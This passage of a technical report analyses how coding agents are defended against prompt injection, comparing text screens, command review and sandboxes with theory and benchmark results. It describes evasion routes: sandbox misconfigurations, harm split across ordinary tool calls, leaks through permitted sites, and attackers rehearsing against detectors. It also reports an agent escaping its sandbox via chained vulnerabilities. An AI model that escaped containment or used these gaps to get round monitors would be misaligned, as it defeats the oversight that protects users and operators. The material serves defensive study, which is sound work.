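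OpenAI uses a narrower list for its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a policy that permits expected sites, blocks some others such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A person or reviewing model still has to judge each new site.

Harmful code can also pass through the sandbox as part of the agent's work. If the comment on issue 12 persuaded the agent to add a security flaw to the export code, the edit would look like the work the developer had asked for. The damage would come when someone merged the code and ran it on the shop's server. Flowsh does not prevent this either, because its policy lets untrusted commands write to the project folder, so developers have to catch the flaw through code review and testing.

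Configuration mistakes can remove the sandbox's protection without the user noticing. If a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it outside, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt. A project's own settings files can also loosen the sandbox unless an administrator has locked it, which is a risky default for someone working on a stranger's code. Administrators can turn off all of these behaviours.

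A bug in the sandbox could also let a command out. Most built-in sandboxes share the computer's kernel with everything else on the machine, while a virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. Even strong isolation can fail against a capable model. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, cites a case in which an OpenAI agent found and used a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox and reach the internet.

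Anthropic says its shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work, because the agent's file tools and some helper programs run outside it. It recommends running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. Willison reports that Rehberger gave similar advice after his August attack on auto mode, and added that users should keep keys and cloud credentials away from the agent.

### Setup, broken tools and use

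Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, though it doesn't say how many users or sessions this covered. The reduction depends on how much of the work can run inside the sandbox, and plenty of ordinary development can't. Docker, which many teams use to run databases and test servers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, GitHub's command-line tool may fail, and Git fails when it connects over SSH, a common way to log in to remote machines.

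The usual remedy for tools that don't work inside a sandbox is to let them run outside it, where they have the developer's full access. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

Not every agent includes a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Hermes leaves isolation to outside software and OpenCode relies on permission rules alone.

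The only published figures on how many people use sandboxes come from a small informal survey by Prasakis. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 never had. Most of those 35 had never considered it, and about a quarter thought it was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were about networking and having to set up their tools again, with eight people mentioning each.

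Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and does not treat the results as representative. A third of the respondents worked in security, so ordinary developers may use sandboxes less. But 26 of the 68 respondents used Codex, whose sandbox is on by default, and some of them may have been using a sandbox without knowing it.

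## Why text screens and execution guards fail in different ways

A text screen has to predict what a model will do after reading certain words, whereas a sandbox enforces the same rule about files and addresses whatever the model has read. Computer scientists have proved limits on both kinds of defence. The proofs help explain the failures in the tests, although we can conclude less from them about real products than some of the papers' titles suggest.

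### Limits on judging text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter can separate permitted text from forbidden text by its meaning. Their first argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete files only if the calculation finishes. To judge that program, a filter must determine whether the calculation will finish, which no procedure can always do. Text can contain programs, so no filter can correctly judge every text by what the programs in it would do.

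The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines or to texts of limited length, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. They assume that a model can write its output in any code the user requests, that the user can decode it, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded. A filter without the code can't rule out that a harmless-looking output is an encoded forbidden text, so it must permit everything or nothing. This result applies only to a model's output. For input, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem alone.

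Detectors are also at a disadvantage because they are usually much smaller than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter with less computing than the model can fail completely. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve, so the model has enough time to solve it but the filter does not.

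The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter has no access to the model's internals when it runs, and that the filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts. The proof shows only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues designed their model to open puzzles and obey the contents, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. They do not show that any coding agent's model behaves this way.

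They also proved a similar result for filters on a model's output, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. A command reviewer is such a filter, so checking the proposed command instead of the incoming text does not remove the difficulty when the harm itself is hard to recognise, as it is in a long script.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model could produce any text, a filter can enforce a rule without mistakes if and only if some procedure can determine, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. A ban on certain phrases meets that condition, but a ban on text that would lead its reader to do harm does not if the reader carries out every program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues caution that an agent does not count as such a reader just because it reads documents.

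The proofs show that a filter will get some texts wrong, but not how often those texts occur, so a filter could still be useful on average. Amer and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that passes the permitted texts on a finite list and blocks everything else. Whatever mix of texts the filter receives, some finite list covers all but a tiny share $\delta$ of them. With that list, the filter never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability below $\delta$. Nobody could write such a list for GitHub issues, but its existence means these theorems set no minimum on a filter's average error.

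A low average error is little comfort against someone who chooses the text deliberately. If an attacker is behind a share $\alpha$ of all uses, gets a harmful item past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and then causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \geq \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Suppose an attacker is behind one use in 10,000, gets past the filter half the time and causes a $100,000 loss each time they do. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, even if the filter almost never errs on ordinary text.

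### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls, operating-system kernels and the sandboxes in coding agents work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that something bad must never happen, and the monitor must be able to recognise a violation at a definite step, from that run alone.

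In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the "no file read" state, which permits everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read" and blocks any later attempt to send. Under this rule, the agent working on issue 12 could open the shop's configuration file, but the upload would then fail however persuasive the stranger's comment was.

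Some useful rules are not safety properties. Whether a secret has leaked can depend on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what the program did send. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that also blocks harmless messages. This is one reason sandboxes reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. A monitor also can't guarantee that something good will happen, so even if it stops the upload, the agent may not repair the export button.

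Schneider's result depends on the monitor observing every relevant step, being able to stop it, and being safe from tampering by the program. Someone must also identify every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The editor file that defeated the standard sandbox in Kim and colleagues' test was a gap of this kind. A monitor can also observe some events that it can't prevent. It can't stop a clock, for example, so it can't guarantee anyone access to a resource within a set number of seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, built the distinction between observing and preventing events into the theory.

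Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), showed that the earlier theory still counted some rules as enforceable that no monitor can enforce. They also separated two causes of failure that people often confuse. A mechanism may lack the information it needs, in which case any other mechanism with the same information will fail too. Or it may have the information but lack the computing power to use it, in which case a better mechanism might succeed.

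That distinction explains why tool outputs made such a difference in Yang and colleagues' test of job cancellations. Without those outputs, the checkers lacked information, and a more capable model could not have supplied it.

Amer and colleagues draw a similar contrast between judging a program in advance and watching it run. No filter can determine for every program, from its text alone, whether it will perform a forbidden action. A monitor that observes every action and can stop it will enforce a ban on that action exactly. But the difficulty returns when a permitted action has harmful content. For example, writing a file is an ordinary action, but the monitor would have to determine whether the code in the file contains a security flaw.

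Rules about shell commands have some of the weaknesses of text screens. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent to upload a copy of a certain data file unless the agent has rewritten the copy first. A policy can state this rule directly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, but can only approximate it if the agent uses a general shell tool, because each event is then just a string of text.

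### How the failures differ

| | Text screen | Command review | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Incoming text, sometimes with the user's request | The proposed command and the user's messages, sometimes with tool outputs | File access and network connections while the command runs |
| Typical misses | Unfamiliar wording or formatting; requests that are hostile only because of who wrote them | Commands that resemble the task; limits nobody stated; scripts it has not read | Damage to permitted files; leaks through permitted sites; gaps in the rules |
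| Is a miss visible? | Rarely, because the attack gets the same verdict as harmless text | Only if someone rereads the commands | Rarely at the time, because a permitted action causes no error, though logs may record it |
| Cost of a false alarm | Lost information, a needless warning or a stopped task | A retry or a question to the user | A tool that doesn't work, or a request for an exception |
| Can an attacker rehearse? | Yes, exactly if the detector is public | Yes, on their own copy of the agent, but without knowing the user's request | Yes, but rewording doesn't help; they need an action the rules permit |

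Practicing an attack beforehand helps most against a text screen, because the attacker can keep the same goal and change only the words. Against a sandbox, the attacker has to find a different way to do the damage, which may not exist. A model that reviews commands is somewhere between the two, because a different command with the same effect may get a different verdict.

A text screen looks for planted instructions, so it cannot catch harm that involves none, as in Rehberger's August 2026 attack or an overzealous cleanup of branches. A reviewer might stop such actions, but they often look like part of the job. Isolation limits the damage even if no one recognises the cause, but it does not protect the files the agent is allowed to change.

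A text screen may skip instructions in trusted places, such as a project's rule file or a tool's own description, or it may flag so many of them that users turn the screen off. Command review and isolation still work if the resulting command is out of place, but they also assume that some sources can be trusted. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents' tool calls, gives the example of an address directory that an attacker has taken over. The monitor correctly follows its rule by looking up the recipient in the directory, gets the attacker's address and allows the message.

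An attacker can also spread the harm over several steps. Glukhov and colleagues showed that someone can assemble a forbidden result from permitted pieces, and a filter that receives only one piece at a time can't recognise the whole. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same danger for agents: planted text can lead to a "harmful sequence of individually ordinary tool calls". Most guards in use check each call separately.

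A monitor with a memory, like Schneider's two-state example, can catch such a sequence, but *Agenra* points out that no monitor can enforce a requirement missing from its policy. More detailed rules about sequences may also depend on records that an attacker can write to. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that today's monitors guarantee safety for only one or a few steps, and that no system reliably extends that guarantee to whole tasks at scale.

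### How layers combine

Since the defences miss different things, using several should help. Suppose a project has a text screen, command review and a sandbox, and that the model follows every planted text it receives. The screen misses 20% of the attacks. The reviewer approves 5% of the commands that follow, and the sandbox fails to stop 7% of the approved ones. The chance that an attack ends in harm is then

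$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.07 = 0.0007 = 0.07\%$$

Of 10,000 attacks, seven would succeed. But the second and third rates must be measured only on attacks that got past the earlier layers. Vendors normally test each defence separately on all the attacks, and multiplying those rates gives the right answer only if the defences fail independently.

Suppose that, tested separately on the same 10,000 attacks, the screen misses 2,000, the reviewer 500 and the sandbox 700. If these misses were independent, about seven attacks would get past all three defences. Now suppose that 300 well-made attacks look like part of the assigned work, send data through a permitted site and defeat all three. At least 300 attacks then succeed, more than 40 times as many, although each defence has the same miss rate. The separate test results alone are compatible with any overall success rate from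 zero to 5%. The rate would be 5% if all 500 attacks that the reviewer misses also got past the other two defences.

The layers are most likely to fail together when they use the same information. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a standard result from statistics to guards on tool calls. For each miss rate, the information a guard uses sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges using only that information can go below it. A second model that reads the same text may correct some of the first one's mistakes, but it is bound by the same minimum. A sandbox can go below that minimum because it acts on the connection the command tries to make.

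Ray adds that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next. A blocked agent may try another way to do the same thing, so a guard's miss rate on recorded sessions, where nothing was blocked, may not hold in live use.

Schneider showed that when several monitors run together, a step goes ahead only if all of them permit it, so adding another can't let through anything the existing ones would have stopped. This doesn't hold when one layer can overrule another, as the language model in CARE could.

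### Why remove the text if a guard can stop the action?

*SPILLWAY*, published in November 2026, gives the best argument for using a text screen alongside an execution guard. A model that has read an injection "keeps working for the attacker" even when a guard blocks its actions. Removing the injection before the model reads it gives the model a chance to finish the user's task.

SPILLWAY protects agents that handle email, payments and similar work. Its main guard checks where an action would send something. It permits a recipient or account that the user named, or one that a tool returned in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender field. An address that appears only in the body of a message fails the check, because anyone could have written it there. A separate rule-based sanitizer records what it removes.

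The destination check also blocks legitimate work, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. A language model can therefore reconsider some refusals. To overturn one, it must judge that the user's task implies the recipient and that the user asked for the action and its content. SPILLWAY never sends the model a refused action whose target appears in the text the sanitizer removed.

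The researchers tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo with three models and four kinds of task. Under the benchmark's standard attack, 30.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and none of 2,847 succeeded with SPILLWAY. The agents completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks with SPILLWAY, 54.0% without it, and 33.2% with ProtectAI v2 as the only defence.

When the parts were tested separately with one small model, the destination check stopped every attack by itself, so the sanitizer could not improve security. The sanitizer did raise the share of user tasks completed under attack, by 10.5 percentage points on the team-chat tasks and 10.0 on the travel tasks. On team chat, this gain recovered only part of the loss caused by the strict check. SPILLWAY completed 28.6% of those tasks under attack, compared with 41.9% for the undefended agent, which also carried out 44.8% of the attacks.

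An attack that imitates the format of the user's own messages provides stronger evidence. Under this attack, the undefended agent completed only 5.2% of office tasks and 9.5% of team-chat tasks. It completed 42.1% and 33.3% with SPILLWAY, and 15.7% and 16.2% with ROPE, a rival defence that leaves the text in place and checks actions before they run. The agent also completes fewer ordinary tasks with ROPE when there is no attack, so the sanitizer does not account for the whole difference between the two defences.

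Removing text can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In a small test in which the attacker controlled the sender's address, the agent completed 54.8% of tasks with all of SPILLWAY, 61.1% with the destination check alone and 60.3% with no defence. Only one of the 126 attacks worked without a defence, so the sanitizer had very little to prevent.

SPILLWAY's layers depend on each other, but here the designers used the dependence to their advantage. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the sanitizer was off, the reviewing model approved a payment to the attacker's account. The sanitizer prevented this by removing the text that named the account, so the payment never came up for review.

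These results carry over to coding agents only in part. The sanitizer's rules include the format of the benchmark's standard attack. The researchers also replayed attacks from two automated attackers, but neither had adapted to SPILLWAY. The destination check needs tools that return names and addresses in labelled fields. A shell returns plain text, so a coding agent would need a different guard, such as network limits. But the argument about unfinished work applies just as well to a sandboxed coding agent.

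Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, published in January, found that a sanitizer can improve security as well. VIGIL first derives limits from the user's request alone. It rewrites tool descriptions and outputs as neutral statements, has the agent consider several possible courses of action, and checks each against the limits and the request before anything runs. The researchers tested it on 949 AgentDojo attacks planted in data and 959 new ones planted in tools' descriptions, results and error messages. They then removed one part at a time. These are the results with the model Qwen3-max:

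| Version | Data attacks that succeeded | Tool attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed safely, data attacks | User tasks completed safely, tool attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.88% | 73.83% | 39.52% | 15.95% |
| VIGIL | 0.32% | 8.13% | 40.57% | 27.53% |
| VIGIL without the sanitizer | 12.33% | 24.19% | 32.67% | 18.56% |
| VIGIL without the check on actions | 6.95% | 45.05% | 35.09% | 13.76% |

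This is close to the comparison missing from the tests of commercial coding agents. The sanitizer stopped many attacks that the action check would have let through, and it was the more important of the two against attacks planted in data. The two layers also worked better together than independent layers would have. If their failures were independent and the rest of VIGIL did not make matters worse, we would expect from the table that at least 2.2% of data attacks and 14.8% of tool attacks would succeed against the full system. The actual rates were 0.32% and 8.13%, perhaps because the sanitizer gave the action check cleaner text.

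The tests used a fixed set of attacks and agents that did not use a shell. VIGIL lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.59% to 74.49% with Qwen3-max, but from 65.31% to 40.82% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fixing issue 12 is a task whose goals emerge from what the agent reads, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits may not suit such tasks.

### Does a screen breed false confidence?

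The opposing view is that a screen can make a project less safe because people trust it too much. Liu notes that detectors are the easiest defence to adopt, since they need no change to the agent or its model. A team that installs one may put off the harder work of narrowing the agent's permissions because it thinks it has already dealt with prompt injection.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that detectors sometimes rate real attacks as almost certainly harmless. It argues that these misses are worse than low-confidence ones because the application then trusts the text more. In its experiments, the detectors responded more to alarming subject matter than to the structure of an injection.

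Published tests can mislead people in the same way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes people's misplaced trust in many text-based defences to how those defences performed against fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues point out that a defence can easily score well. The standard fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence tested on that model would look excellent.

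These findings show that strong trust in a text screen would be misplaced, but it would take a study of developers to show whether installing one makes them careless. Trust in a sandbox can be misplaced too, since a configuration mistake can switch it off without the developer noticing.

A clean verdict from a text screen is less reassuring when the attacker has practised getting past it. On the Gemini CLI project, about one item in 1,800 contained a hidden attack. If a detector catches 82% of such attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, an item that passes has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing an attack. If the attacker has practised until nine in ten of their texts get through, the chance is about one in 2,000, hardly better than before the check. A developer can't tell from the score which case applies. It is therefore sensible to keep the screen but never to give the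 agent more permissions because an item passed.
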